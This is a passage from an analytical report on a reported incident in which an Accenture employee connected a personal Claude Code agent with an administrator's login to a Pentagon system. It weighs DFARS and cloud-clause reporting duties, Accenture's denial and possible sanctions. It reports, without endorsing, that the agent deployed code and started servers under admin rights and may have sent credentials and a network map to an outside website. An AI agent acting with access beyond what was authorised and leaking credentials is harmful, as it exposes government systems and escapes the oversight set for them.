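The system might count as a national security system even though it is on an unclassified network, because the legal definition includes systems used for intelligence activities. No outlet reports what the intelligence agencies use the system for.

If the San Francisco court is right, none of these measures stops Accenture from using Claude for its commercial clients. Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have ended the company's whole partnership with Anthropic. The court found nothing in section 3252 letting him order contractors to drop a supplier on work unrelated to the covered systems. Contractors may still hesitate. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In the spring, the law firm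 Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* noted that the government had not issued an exclusion order under the 2018 act or any government-wide instructions.

### Which rules were in force when

The table covers every date on which the agent could have been running.

| Period in 2026 | Authorisation rules | Anthropic's position | AI models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform |
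|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 26 February | The older rules | No bar. The department uses Claude through other companies' platforms | Gemini |
| 27 February to 4 March | The older rules | Trump and Hegseth announce the bar. The formal designation follows on 3 March | Gemini |
| 5 March to 1 September | The older rules | Components have 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The San Francisco court rules for the company twice, but the section 4713 designation stays in force | Gemini, then also ChatGPT and Grok from 31 August |
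| 2 to 7 September | The older rules | The 180 days are over | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok |
| 8 September to 28 October | The older rules and Instruction 8430.01 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation on 25 September | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok |

The missing dates hardly affect the question of authorisation, because the employee needed an authorised tool in all of these periods. They matter more for the bar on Anthropic, but even an agent that started on 1 January and ran for two full months would still have been running when Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. If every start date from 1 January to the end of August is equally likely, there is about a three in four chance that the whole run came after the memo of 5 March, and a little over a one in five chance that it overlapped with Instruction 8430.01.

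An employee who connected the agent in January might not have known that the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute. By March the president had publicly denounced the company, and a programmer using its product on a Pentagon network would have had trouble missing the news. The 180-day removal period isn't much of an excuse either, because it gave components time to replace tools they already relied on, not permission to connect new ones.

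### The approved alternatives

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The department intended the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, so the Accenture employee may well have been eligible. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Gemini version is cleared for impact level 5, which includes controlled unclassified information (CUI). Officials had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute prevented it.

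SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used the platform by 1 May. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, also at level 5 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Months of security testing came first (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) describes a predecessor to the platform, an Army workspace for language models that the Pentagon extended in June 2025 to the combatant commands and several central offices.

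A programmer could have asked Gemini for code and copied it into the project by hand, which corresponds to level 1 on the working group's scale. An agent does much more, such as reading the project, running the tests and starting the server. At launch, the Pentagon's ChatGPT mainly offered chat, files, projects and customised assistants for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics.

On 19 February 2026 the Pentagon's AI office and the Army asked companies to propose AI coding tools. According to their notice, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, the department's developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to AI coding tools that are common elsewhere. The two offices wanted assistants built into code editors and agents that work from the command line, as Claude Code does. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for 'tens of thousands' of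 users* reports that the tools were for military and civilian developers, so a contractor's employee might not have received one anyway.

The Army cancelled the request on 20 April. The cancellation notice, reproduced in Army Contracting Command's *Solicitation for AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Tools and Platforms* (2026), gives no reason. Some teams may still have had approved coding tools. The department has nearly 50 software factories, units that build and deliver its software, and each can have its own approved set. The February admission was about the lack of a standard tool for everyone.

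### Whether missing tools explain the unauthorised one

The Pentagon may have driven programmers to personal accounts by failing to give them coding agents, though the evidence does not prove it. The February notice described a tool almost exactly like the one the employee reportedly connected. GenAI.mil's rapid growth shows that many people will use an approved tool when they have one. The working group tells teams to check that approved tools are on the computers where people do their work, which suggests that they sometimes aren't.

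If missing tools were the main cause, though, personal accounts should become much less common as employers buy AI services. Verizon found that the share of users with outside accounts fell only slightly over a year when many employers were presumably buying such services. This is weak evidence, because Verizon's figures don't separate people who had an approved tool from people who didn't. A better test would compare unauthorised use in software factories with and without an approved coding agent.

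Accenture's partnership with Anthropic also counts against a simple version of the argument, because the firm had many official Claude Code accounts, though perhaps none for defence projects.

The larger difficulty is that the employee reportedly wanted an agent that would deploy code and start servers automatically, using an administrator's login. The February notice called for human oversight, central administration and usage records, and under the working group's advice an agent on a CUI system would have started at level 0 or 1. An approved tool that followed those rules would have been slower than what the employee reportedly set up, and someone in a hurry might have bypassed it too.

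The lack of an approved coding agent probably helps explain why a programmer turned to Claude Code, but it explains much less about the choice of an administrator's login. With an approved agent, the code and passwords the agent read would not have gone to Anthropic's commercial servers. But with the same login and internet access, it could still have sent a network map to an outside website.

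## Whether the incident had to be reported

WIRED's sources say that Accenture did not at first report the matter to the government, and that its staff did not treat it as serious or urgent. Both Bot Mutiny and Constantin limit the claim to the company's initial response, so Accenture may have reported it later. The usual deadline is 72 hours, but no outlet gives a date for the discovery or for any report, so the coverage does not establish whether Accenture met it.

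### What the DFARS clause requires

The 72 hours come from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the general federal purchasing rules. Contracting officers must put the clause in all defence contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf products, so Accenture's contract very probably contains it. The duty to report depends on four definitions in the clause's text, DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024):

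- A *cyber incident* is any action taken through computer networks that results in a compromise, or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it.
- A *compromise* is a disclosure of information to unauthorised people. The term also covers a breach of a system's security policy in which an unauthorised disclosure, change, loss or copy "may have occurred", whether or not anyone intended it.
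- *Covered defense information* is, roughly, CUI that the Pentagon supplies for a contract or that the contractor handles while carrying it out.
- A *covered contractor information system* is an unclassified system "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information.

None of these definitions requires an attacker. Under the clause, an employee who accidentally sends a password to the wrong company has caused a "compromise", although security staff usually use that word when an intruder has obtained something.

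A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting such a system, or covered defense information held there, has to look for evidence of compromise, identify the affected computers, data and accounts, and report to the Pentagon within 72 hours of the discovery. Weekends count, so a contractor that discovers an incident on Friday afternoon has until Monday afternoon. The same duties apply to incidents affecting support that the contract designates as critical to operations, such as airlift, but a coding environment seems unlikely to qualify.

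When the Pentagon was finalising the rule, some companies argued that 72 hours was too short to investigate and confirm an incident, and several wanted the department to delete the words "or potentially" from the definition, according to the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016). The department kept the words and told contractors to report whatever they know within 72 hours and send the rest later. So a company can't wait until its investigation is finished to decide whether to report.

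#### When the clock starts

The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the two months when the agent went unnoticed don't count against Accenture. But the clause doesn't define discovery. It makes more sense to count from when someone responsible for the system or its security learned that an unapproved agent had administrative access than from the first day, when only the employee knew about the agent. If the employee's knowledge counted as the company's, the deadline would have passed within the first week, which seems harsh because the employee may not have thought there was anything to report.

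The Pentagon may also have found the agent itself and told Accenture. The clause has no exception for incidents the government already knows about, so Accenture might still have had to file a report. But a failure to report would then matter much less, because the people who needed the warning would already have known.

#### Evidence, and who would know about a report

A contractor that discovers an incident must preserve images (complete copies) of the affected systems and any relevant monitoring data until at least 90 days after it submits its report, so that the Pentagon can ask for them. If the company doesn't report the incident, the 90 days never start, and the clause sets no date after which it can discard the evidence.

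Copying the agent's history promptly would have been especially useful here, because Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default, and an investigator could have lost a day of it for each day of delay. Staff who didn't think the matter was urgent could have lost evidence this way even if someone else filed the report on time.

Contractors file their reports through a Pentagon website called DIBNet, which they access with a digital certificate. The department's Cyber Crime Center receives each report and passes it to the contracting officer. The government must protect the company's information against unauthorised release, so outsiders can't look up whether Accenture filed a report. In a company of Accenture's size, a small compliance or legal team probably handles these filings, and an engineer who worked on the incident could sincerely believe that nobody had reported it even if the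 team had. The allegation is more credible if one of WIRED's sources was involved in deciding whether to report, but none of the coverage describes the sources' jobs.

### Which version applied in 2026

The Pentagon reorganised these rules in 2026 as part of a wider rewrite of federal purchasing law. It used class deviations, which are memos that tell contracting officers to apply new text before the formal regulations change. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), issued in July to replace a version of 29 June, moves the policy on safeguarding and reporting from DFARS subpart 204.73 to a new section, 240.370. The clause is still numbered 252.204-7012, and the new section keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline and the definition of a covered contractor information system.

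The same memo implements the suspension of the next phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme. The law firm Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer as writing that the clause's requirements "are still in effect", though some contractors may have taken the suspension for a general relaxation of the rules.

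Accenture's duties depend on the version of the rule in its contract. The Pentagon explained in 2016 that switching a contract to a newer version generally requires the contractor's signature, so an older contract may have older wording. This probably makes little difference, because the rule already included the 72-hour reporting deadline and the words "potentially adverse" by 2016.

### Whether a contractor's clause covers a Pentagon system

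The best argument that Accenture had no duty under this clause is that the system may not have been a contractor's system. The coverage describes a Defense Department system on the department's own network. If the Pentagon owned and operated it, it falls outside the clause's definition. The clause's second trigger wouldn't apply either, because it covers only defence information that resides in a contractor's system. Read literally, clause 252.204-7012 wouldn't require Accenture to report an employee's leak of CUI from a purely Pentagon system.

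But the clause could still apply in at least two ways.

Accenture may have operated the system, as companies often do for the government under contract. The definition includes systems that a contractor operates, whoever owns them, and another part of the clause mentions covered systems that are part of a service "operated on behalf of the Government". In WIRED's account, Accenture's staff could decide how urgent the problem was, which suggests that the company had some responsibility for the system. But those staff may have been the employee's managers, with no role in running it.

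The agent may also have run on an Accenture computer. Claude Code normally runs on the user's computer, and if that was a company laptop holding CUI for the contract, the laptop was a covered contractor information system. The agent could have sent material from the laptop to Anthropic or to the outside website, even though the Pentagon owned the network the laptop was connected to. This argument mostly fails if the employee used a Pentagon laptop or a remote desktop that stored nothing locally. A privately owned laptop is harder to classify because it is debatable whether an employee operates it "for" the contractor.

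Accenture's contract and the make of one laptop might therefore settle whether the best-known reporting rule applied at all. Neither is public.

### Other duties to report

A gap in clause 252.204-7012 would not necessarily have let Accenture stay silent, because the clause leaves a contractor's other reporting duties in place.

The most relevant clause may be DFARS 252.239-7010, *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), which applies when a contractor uses cloud computing to provide information technology services under its contract. The employee reportedly wanted the agent to start cloud servers, so Accenture may well have been providing such a service. The clause requires the contractor to report "all cyber incidents" related to the service. It defines a cyber incident in the same words as the other clause, but it doesn't require the affected system to belong to a contractor.

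The cloud clause itself sets no reporting deadline in hours, but it requires the contractor to follow the Pentagon's security guide for cloud computing. The department's 2016 explanation refers to reporting requirements in that guide. In the same explanation, the department rejected a suggestion that cloud companies should report only actual or reasonably suspected disclosures of customer data. It reasoned that an incident in shared infrastructure could affect the department's data even if nobody had yet seen any data leave.

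Two other parts of the cloud clause closely fit the allegation. Under the first, the contractor may not disclose government data unless the contract authorises it, and must make sure its employees don't either. "Government data" means anything the government creates or obtains in its official business, so a map of part of NIPRNet would almost certainly count, even if nobody had marked it as CUI. The second covers *spillage*, the transfer of classified information or CUI to a system not authorised to hold it. A contractor that discovers a spillage must cooperate with the contracting officer to address it. If the agent read CUI and sent it to Anthropic's commercial servers, that was probably a spillage even if the outside website received nothing.

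The general rules on CUI add little. The Pentagon applies the government's CUI programme to its contractors through clause 252.204-7012 (Federal Register, 2025), so it again matters whose system it was. Instruction 5200.48, the department's own CUI policy, is addressed mainly to its components.

The Pentagon also has incident-handling rules for the networks it runs. These bind the offices in charge of the networks, but a contractor's employee would normally have to follow them too, under the contract's security terms or the agreement users sign for an account. Such agreements commonly require users to report security problems promptly to a named office. The terms that applied here aren't public, but it seems very likely that a contractor that found an unapproved agent with administrator rights on a Pentagon system would have some duty to tell the Pentagon. It is less certain that the 72-hour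 deadline would apply.

### The June 2026 document is a proposed rule

According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED cites a June 2026 Federal Register document for the 72-hour duty. The document concerns the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules for the whole government. The description matches a proposed rule on CUI that the FAR Council published on 23 June, which could not have bound Accenture because it was not yet in force.

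PolicyRisk's regulation tracker entry *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* (2026) lists the document as a proposed rule. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), an official notice from the same week, also calls it a proposed rule and describes changes that would follow "if finalized". WIRED could conceivably have meant this notice, but it deals with paperwork estimates and creates no duty to report incidents either.

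The proposal would mainly affect companies that work for civilian agencies, many of which have never had a rule like the Pentagon's. An earlier draft, from January 2025, gave contractors eight hours to report an incident. According to Mayer Brown, the FAR Council changed this to 72 hours to match the DFARS clause and to allow more accurate first reports. WIRED's figure is correct for defence contractors covered by the DFARS clause, who had followed that deadline for years before the proposal. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, WIRED also applies the duty to Defense Department employees, while both the clause and the proposal are written for contractors.

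The mistake could affect a judgement about Accenture because the proposal defines an incident more narrowly than the DFARS clause, which makes it the more lenient standard. The proposal covers unauthorised disclosure of CUI, improper changes to it or destruction of it, and unauthorised access to the system that holds it. The 2026 version dropped the word "suspected" and excludes improper handling that leads to none of these results. The DFARS clause still includes effects that are only potentially adverse.

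The proposal had apparently not become final by early December 2026. Secureframe's *The FAR CUI Rule* (2026), a compliance company's guide, reports that the comment period closed on 23 July with 96 comments. On 1 October, Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) described the wider overhaul as still under way. Even a final rule would bind a company only if its contract contained the new clause. Companies would still report incidents on defence contracts to DIBNet.

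### Three versions of what happened

Whether Accenture had to report the incident depends on what data left the network as well as whose system it was. The table applies each possible rule to three versions of the incident. "Nothing sensitive left" means that the website received nothing and that the agent's traffic to Anthropic contained no credentials or CUI. It doesn't mean that no data left at all, since an agent that worked for two months must have sent Anthropic something.

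| Rule | Nothing sensitive left | Credentials left, but no CUI | CUI left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS clause, if a covered contractor system was affected | Probably a report, because of the potential harm | A report | A report |
| Cloud clause, if Accenture provided a cloud service | Probably a report, for the same reason | A report | A report, and cooperation in dealing with the spillage |
| Account agreement and other contract terms, if only Pentagon systems were affected | Probably a report of the unapproved tool | Very probably a report | Very probably a report |
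| Proposed FAR rule, had it been in force | A report only if the agent's own access counts as unauthorised | A report only if the agent's access, or an outsider's, counts as unauthorised | A report |

#### Nothing sensitive left

Accenture's case for not reporting is strongest here. It could argue that an employee used their own valid access to do their own work with an unapproved tool, and that no harm resulted. An employer might treat that as a disciplinary matter.

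The clause's wording makes this argument difficult. An outside service was directing an administrator's account on a system full of CUI, which looks like a potentially adverse effect on the system even if no harm followed. Whoever found the agent also couldn't have known immediately that no data had left the system. At that point an unauthorised disclosure "may have occurred", and the clause counts that as a compromise if the set-up broke the system's security policy.

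The reporting period would therefore start when Accenture found the agent and understood what access it had. If the company checked complete traffic records on the first day and ruled out a leak, it could more reasonably have decided that there was no incident to report. An investigation that ruled out a leak two months later would have come long after the deadline.

#### Credentials left, but no CUI

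This version is the closest to WIRED's account, which mentions credentials and a network map but no documents.

Losing a password can trigger the clause about protecting defence information even if the password isn't defence information itself. The definition of compromise refers to disclosing "information" of any kind, and the reporting duty applies to incidents that affect a covered system as well as those that affect the information in it. A system is clearly affected when a stranger may hold an administrator's password to it. The map might also be CUI, since the government's list of CUI categories includes information about the weaknesses of information systems.

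Suppose an Accenture engineer finds the agent at 10 a.m. on Monday, and a colleague finds the outgoing passwords in a log on Wednesday afternoon. The safest reading is that the report is still due at 10 a.m. on Thursday. The passwords are new evidence about an incident the company had already discovered, so they belong in the first report or a follow-up. If Accenture had good reason to think Monday's discovery was harmless, it could argue that the reporting period began on Wednesday, which would move the deadline to Saturday afternoon.

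#### CUI left

Disclosing CUI to an unauthorised company is a compromise under any reading of the term. If Accenture disclosed CUI this way and the CUI was on a covered contractor system, it would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

This version is more likely than the coverage suggests because the recipient could be Anthropic. An agent that wrote code for a system holding CUI might have read some of it within the first hour. Accenture could have ruled this out only with a complete record of the files the agent had opened.

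If the CUI went from a Pentagon system to an outside company without passing through any contractor's system, the 72-hour clause might not apply even to this version. The deadline would then come from the cloud clause and the guide it refers to, or from the contract and the department's own rules.

### Why a contractor might stay silent

Matt Triner, the founder of Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this one is "absolutely one that would need to be reported". His view fits the clause's broad definitions, and he is probably right about all three versions if a covered system was involved. The summaries don't mention whether he considered who operated the system, and the case for a 72-hour duty is weakest on that question.

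Triner also gave a reason why a company might keep quiet. According to 凤凰网's summary, he said the government wants contractors to deliver faster at lower cost, but a contractor that admits to a security incident risks losing contracts. Accenture does a lot of defence work, so its managers would have had a motive to hope that a problem was minor. That motive isn't evidence that they hid anything, though, and staff who misjudged the problem would have behaved in much the same way at first.

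The Pentagon has tried to weaken this incentive. Under DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, contracting officers may not treat an incident report by itself as evidence of inadequate security, and they must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before assessing the contractor's compliance. In 2016 the department also started work on a separate rule to give companies that report incidents some protection from liability.

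This protection is limited because the contracting officer still considers the incident as part of an overall assessment. A company that reports an incident must also hand over system images and other evidence if the Pentagon asks. In this case the evidence might have shown that an unapproved AI tool, from a supplier the Pentagon was trying to remove, had used an administrator's login. A contractor could be confident that the government wouldn't penalise the report itself and still worry about what it would reveal. Failing to report also carries legal risk, including possible penalties, but only if somebody outside the company finds out.

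## What Accenture's denial covers

Accenture denies that it broke any reporting rule. Its spokesperson gave WIRED a three-sentence reply, which Bot Mutiny quotes in full. The first sentence, "We take all concerns seriously", makes no claim about the allegations. The other two make four claims: someone investigated the allegations, the investigation was thorough and independent, it found them "without merit", and Accenture "fully complied" with its legal and contractual obligations. The company does not plainly deny in the reply that the employee connected the agent or that data left the network.

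### The four claims

An investigation probably did take place. Accenture's reply is the only public evidence of it, but a company has little reason to invent one. The allegations it covered are less clear. If WIRED's questions prompted the investigation, it may have lasted only days or weeks. If it began earlier, someone had probably complained inside Accenture before WIRED called, and that complaint could have been narrower than the published story. For example, an investigator who was asked whether a manager had hidden a breach might never have had to decide what the agent sent to the website.

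"Independently" could describe an outside forensic firm, a law firm, a Pentagon investigator, or Accenture auditors who didn't answer to the project's managers. A Pentagon finding would carry the most weight, and Accenture would have had an obvious reason to mention one unless the department had asked it not to. A law firm can be competent and honest, but Accenture would be its client and could keep the findings confidential. InternetUA writes that Accenture carried out the independent investigation itself, which is more than the spokesperson said.

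A thorough investigation would have needed the agent's session records, the machine it ran on and the gateway logs, and Accenture may have controlled only some of these. If the investigators started late, Claude Code might already have deleted the session records. They could then have honestly reported that they found no evidence of a leak.

Companies often describe lawsuits as "without merit." A lawsuit can lack merit even if everything described in it happened, if those events broke no law. Accenture could therefore mean that the events didn't happen, that the evidence didn't prove them, or that they happened and nobody did anything wrong. The word "false" would have been clearer, but press offices use "without merit" out of habit, so Accenture may not have chosen it for its legal meaning.

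The claim about obligations is the boldest because the Pentagon could check it. It would be true if Accenture had no duty to report the incident, or if it reported it in time. If its engineers dismissed the incident at first but its lawyers then reported it in time, both WIRED's sources and the spokesperson would be right.

The claim is harder to defend if the Pentagon's cloud clause applied and the agent sent government data to anyone, including Anthropic. Accenture might answer that it had forbidden personal tools and that one employee disobeyed. That could be a fair point about blame, but a company is usually responsible to its customer for what its staff do under the contract.

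Outsiders can't check whether Accenture complied, and the company's record on this subject is mixed. Reuters' *Accenture says US Justice Dept probing its services to government* reported that in October 2023 the company disclosed criminal and civil investigations of its federal unit. One or more employees had allegedly given the government inaccurate information about the unit's compliance with federal security controls, but the unit had brought the matter to the government voluntarily.

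### How Accenture has answered other allegations

The company has sometimes been more specific. In June 2024 a hacker using the name 888 claimed to have data on more than 32,000 Accenture employees. Defence Connect's *Accenture says data leak claims false, only 3 affected* quotes the company as saying it had analysed the published data and found only three names and e-mail addresses, a number that anyone with a copy of the data could check.

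In July 2026 an attacker using the same name offered 35 GB of Accenture data for sale. This time the company confirmed an incident. According to eSecurity Planet, it called the incident isolated, said it had fixed the source, and reported no effect on its operations. CRN's *Accenture Confirms Security Incident After Hacker Claims Data Haul* reports that the company declined to give details such as how much data the attacker took or whether any of it belonged to customers.

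In both cases the hacker had published a sample, so other people could check the evidence Accenture was responding to. Nobody has published a sample from the Pentagon system. This pattern could mean that Accenture admits only what outsiders can prove, or that it confirms real incidents and denies false ones. Two cases are too few to tell which. Accenture may also be less free to discuss a defence customer's system than its own.

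### What the company left open

When WIRED pressed for more, Accenture did not say who had investigated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it also did not dispute that there had been "what could be characterized as an incident". InternetUA goes further, reporting that the company did not deny the incident itself. Constantin and 凤凰网 mention only that Accenture did not say who had investigated.

The milder wording is broad enough that the incident could be an employee installing Claude Code on a work laptop and removing it the same day. A spokesperson who won't add to a prepared statement also won't dispute anything, whatever the question. Even so, a company that was sure the employee never connected an agent could have said so in one sentence, and I would expect most companies to want to.

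Accenture does not appear to have added anything to its denial by early December 2026. Its last results call before WIRED published the story was scheduled for 1 October, four weeks earlier (Accenture, 2026). In its summary of risks, Accenture's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to 31 May warns only in general terms about failures to protect client data and legal action over the use of AI.

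If a later filing didn't mention the alleged incident, that wouldn't prove much either. Listed companies have to disclose what is material to investors. Accenture's revenue in that quarter was $18.7 billion, and all its defence contracts together equal about 3% of that.

### Four readings of the record

The reported connection may never have happened. That would fit the denial best and explain why no document has appeared and no other outlet has found its own source. But WIRED has more than one source, and its story includes details that a rumour would probably lack, such as a particular website with a known flaw. Accenture also did not dispute that an incident occurred, which counts slightly against this explanation. The sources could have misunderstood an approved trial of a coding agent, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes an approved trial of Claude Code unlikely for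 most of 2026.

Alternatively, the employee may have connected the agent, but no credentials or map reached the website. That would explain why WIRED wrote "appears" and why Accenture's staff saw no emergency. Someone might have found the website in the agent's list of connected tools and inferred a transfer that never happened. It would then be reasonable to call the allegation of a leak "without merit". "Fully complied" would be harder to defend, because connecting an unapproved agent probably broke the rules by itself, and the agent must have sent some data to Anthropic.

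A third possibility is that the whole story is true, including the transfer, but the 72-hour rule did not require Accenture to report it, perhaps because the Pentagon owned and ran the system. "Without merit" would then have to mean that the company did nothing wrong, which is hard to accept if an employee sent out an administrator's password. Accenture must also have met any other reporting duties in the contract.

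Finally, the denial may be wrong. That would explain everything the sources describe, and why Accenture wouldn't name the investigator. Accenture had a motive to lie, since the same quarterly report mentions a decline in its US federal business. But the Pentagon has records that could show the denial was false, and being caught lying to the Pentagon could hurt Accenture far more than the incident itself. An honest mistake is more plausible than a lie. Accenture had about 799,000 staff at the end of May, so a spokesperson has to rely on what colleagues report, and those colleagues may have relied on an investigation with missing logs.

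The second reading seems to conflict least with the record, because it requires only that Accenture overstated its compliance and that WIRED's sources inferred too much from what they saw. This preference is weak and depends partly on two outlets' paraphrases of what the company didn't dispute.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Bot Mutiny quotes the Pentagon's reply that it "does not comment on the status of its networks or systems". Officials have to apply such a policy every time, because if they denied false stories and declined to comment on true ones, every refusal would amount to a confirmation. The reply is therefore what one would expect whether or not the agent ever ran. Other agencies sometimes comment, as the FBI did three weeks earlier about the separate breach that DiMolfetta reported, but the FBI doesn't follow the Pentagon's policy, so the contrast is weak evidence about this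 case.

Anthropic referred WIRED to two prohibitions in its *Usage Policy*. One forbids interfering with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure, which poorly describes writing code for a Pentagon system. The other forbids users to "bypass security controls such as authentication systems" without authorisation. That is closer to the claim that the agent got around the normal login controls, though the employee might argue that they logged in properly and only let the agent use the access this gave them.

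Another part of the policy fits the allegation better. It makes users responsible for the agents they deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. If the agent sent the credentials out while using a tool, Anthropic could hold the employee responsible under its terms, even if the employee never asked for the transfer. The policy doesn't cover whether the model behaved well.

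Pointing to a rule doesn't establish that anyone broke it. Anthropic may not have known which account was involved, and it had reasons to say little, as it was in court against the Pentagon and Accenture was an important partner. In March, Accenture expected to more than double its work with a group of AI and data companies that included Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026).

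Anthropic might still have useful evidence, because it monitors use of its products to enforce the policy. It can also suspend or close an account. No outlet reports whether Anthropic looked for the account in this case.

### Anonymous sources against an unsupported denial

WIRED's sources gave specific details, and a document could disprove any of them. Readers can't tell how the sources learned these details or whether they had a grievance against Accenture. Accenture has better access to the records, but it gave its conclusion without sharing the evidence. Its spokesperson is also unnamed, although the company has to stand behind the statement.

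A bare denial should change a reader's mind only a little, because companies deny true stories as well as false ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader is 70% confident that the employee connected the agent, and that a company would issue a denial like this 95% of the time if the story were false and 60% of the time if it were true. The reader's confidence should then fall to about 60%.

A denial that named the investigator and summarised the evidence would be much stronger evidence against the story, because issuing one about a true story would be dangerous. If companies issued such denials for half of false stories and 5% of true ones, the same reader's belief in the story should fall to about 19%.

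These documents would do more to settle the matter than further statements from either side:

| Document | Who would have it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The investigation report, with its terms of reference | Accenture and the investigator | Which allegations the investigator examined, and with what evidence |
| The agent's session record | The employee, or an investigator who copied it in time | Whether the agent worked on the system, and what it sent |
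| Records of the personal Claude account | Anthropic, if it still has them | Whether text from the system reached the model |
| Gateway logs | The Pentagon | Whether data went to the website, and how much |
| An incident report, or letters to the contracting officer | The Pentagon and Accenture | Whether and when Accenture told the government |
| The contract | The Pentagon and Accenture | Who operated the system, and which duties applied |

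An incident report filed within 72 hours of the discovery could largely vindicate both sides, since it would confirm that something happened and that Accenture reported it on time. The lack of a report would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened, that Accenture had no duty to report what happened, or that Accenture concealed it.

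## What has followed for the Pentagon and its contractors

None of these documents has become public. By early December 2026, no outlet had reported an inquiry, a letter from Congress, a contract action, new Pentagon guidance or a change at Accenture in response to WIRED's story. Later coverage only retells that story. One retelling, *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news site 商傳媒, notes that nobody has publicly established whether the 72-hour reporting clause applied or whether Accenture broke it.

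Five weeks without public news is weak evidence that nothing is happening. A contracting officer's letters to a company are normally private, and so is a decision to cancel one person's account. A whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, starts under seal for at least 60 days, and often much longer, while the Justice Department decides whether to join the case. Accenture's investors haven't had a regular chance to ask questions, because the company usually reports its autumn results in the second half of December.

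Two events from the same weeks were not responses to WIRED's story. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill that would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, but that was on 8 October, three weeks before the story. On 3 November the Justice Department announced a $13 million cybersecurity settlement with another defence contractor, over conduct that ended in 2024.

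### The FBI case

The nearest precedent also involves Accenture. On 5 October the FBI removed an unnamed Accenture contractor over a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of bureau employees. These included descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence jobs, the street addresses of people who work with human sources, and medical and psychiatric records, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026).

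The weakness was in PeopleSoft, Oracle's personnel software. In June, Google warned that hackers linked to a group called ShinyHunters were attacking organisations that used it, and Oracle issued fixes the same day. In September, ShinyHunters said it had used PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's job site. The bureau's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, confirmed that a contractor had failed to install a patch and that the FBI had removed the contractor. He didn't name the software or the company, but two anonymous sources told Winter and Satter that they were PeopleSoft and Accenture. Accenture told Winter and Satter it was proud to support the FBI and didn't answer their questions about the patch.

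The FBI acknowledged its breach, and a known group claimed responsibility for it, but the Pentagon won't comment on the allegation about its network, and nobody claims that an attacker was involved. The alleged conduct also differs, because the FBI contractor's failure to patch a large personnel system can have an ordinary explanation, such as the slowness and difficulty of the work, whereas connecting a personal AI account to a Pentagon system takes a deliberate step.

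商傳媒 reports no confirmed link between the two contractors, though it wrongly dates the FBI case to 2025. The similarity is weak evidence about whether WIRED's story is true, because a company with thousands of staff on federal work will have some bad incidents, and two in a month could easily be coincidence.

The FBI case is a better guide to consequences. The breach was confirmed and involved very sensitive data, but the only reported sanction was against one person. No outlet reports that the FBI ended a contract with Accenture.

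### What the Pentagon could do

Removing a person is the quickest remedy and needs the least proof. A government customer controls who has accounts on its networks, so it can cancel access on suspicion alone. Many service contracts also let the contracting officer require a company to remove an employee from the work. The Pentagon or Accenture may have removed the employee months ago without announcing it.

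The government can terminate nearly any contract "for convenience", without showing that the contractor did anything wrong, but it then has to pay for work already done and for reasonable costs of winding up. Termination for default requires a real failure to perform. For most failures other than late delivery, the contracting officer must first give the company time to correct the problem, usually at least ten days. A company that had already disconnected the agent and changed the passwords would have a good argument that it had corrected the problem, and it could also appeal a termination for default.

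Suspension and debarment are much more serious because they bar a company or individual from new contracts across the federal government. Under the long-standing purchasing rules, an official can suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" of misconduct if the government needs immediate protection. A suspension normally lasts up to a year, with a possible six-month extension, unless legal proceedings begin. Debarment usually lasts up to three years and requires a conviction, a civil judgment, or proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred. The official has to consider whether the contractor is trustworthy now, so a company can often avoid debarment by dismissing the people responsible and improving its controls. Existing contracts usually continue during a suspension or debarment.

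An official could debar the employee and leave Accenture alone. Debarring the whole company over one employee's coding agent seems very unlikely unless an investigation found that managers knew about a serious leak and hid it.

#### How much federal business Accenture has

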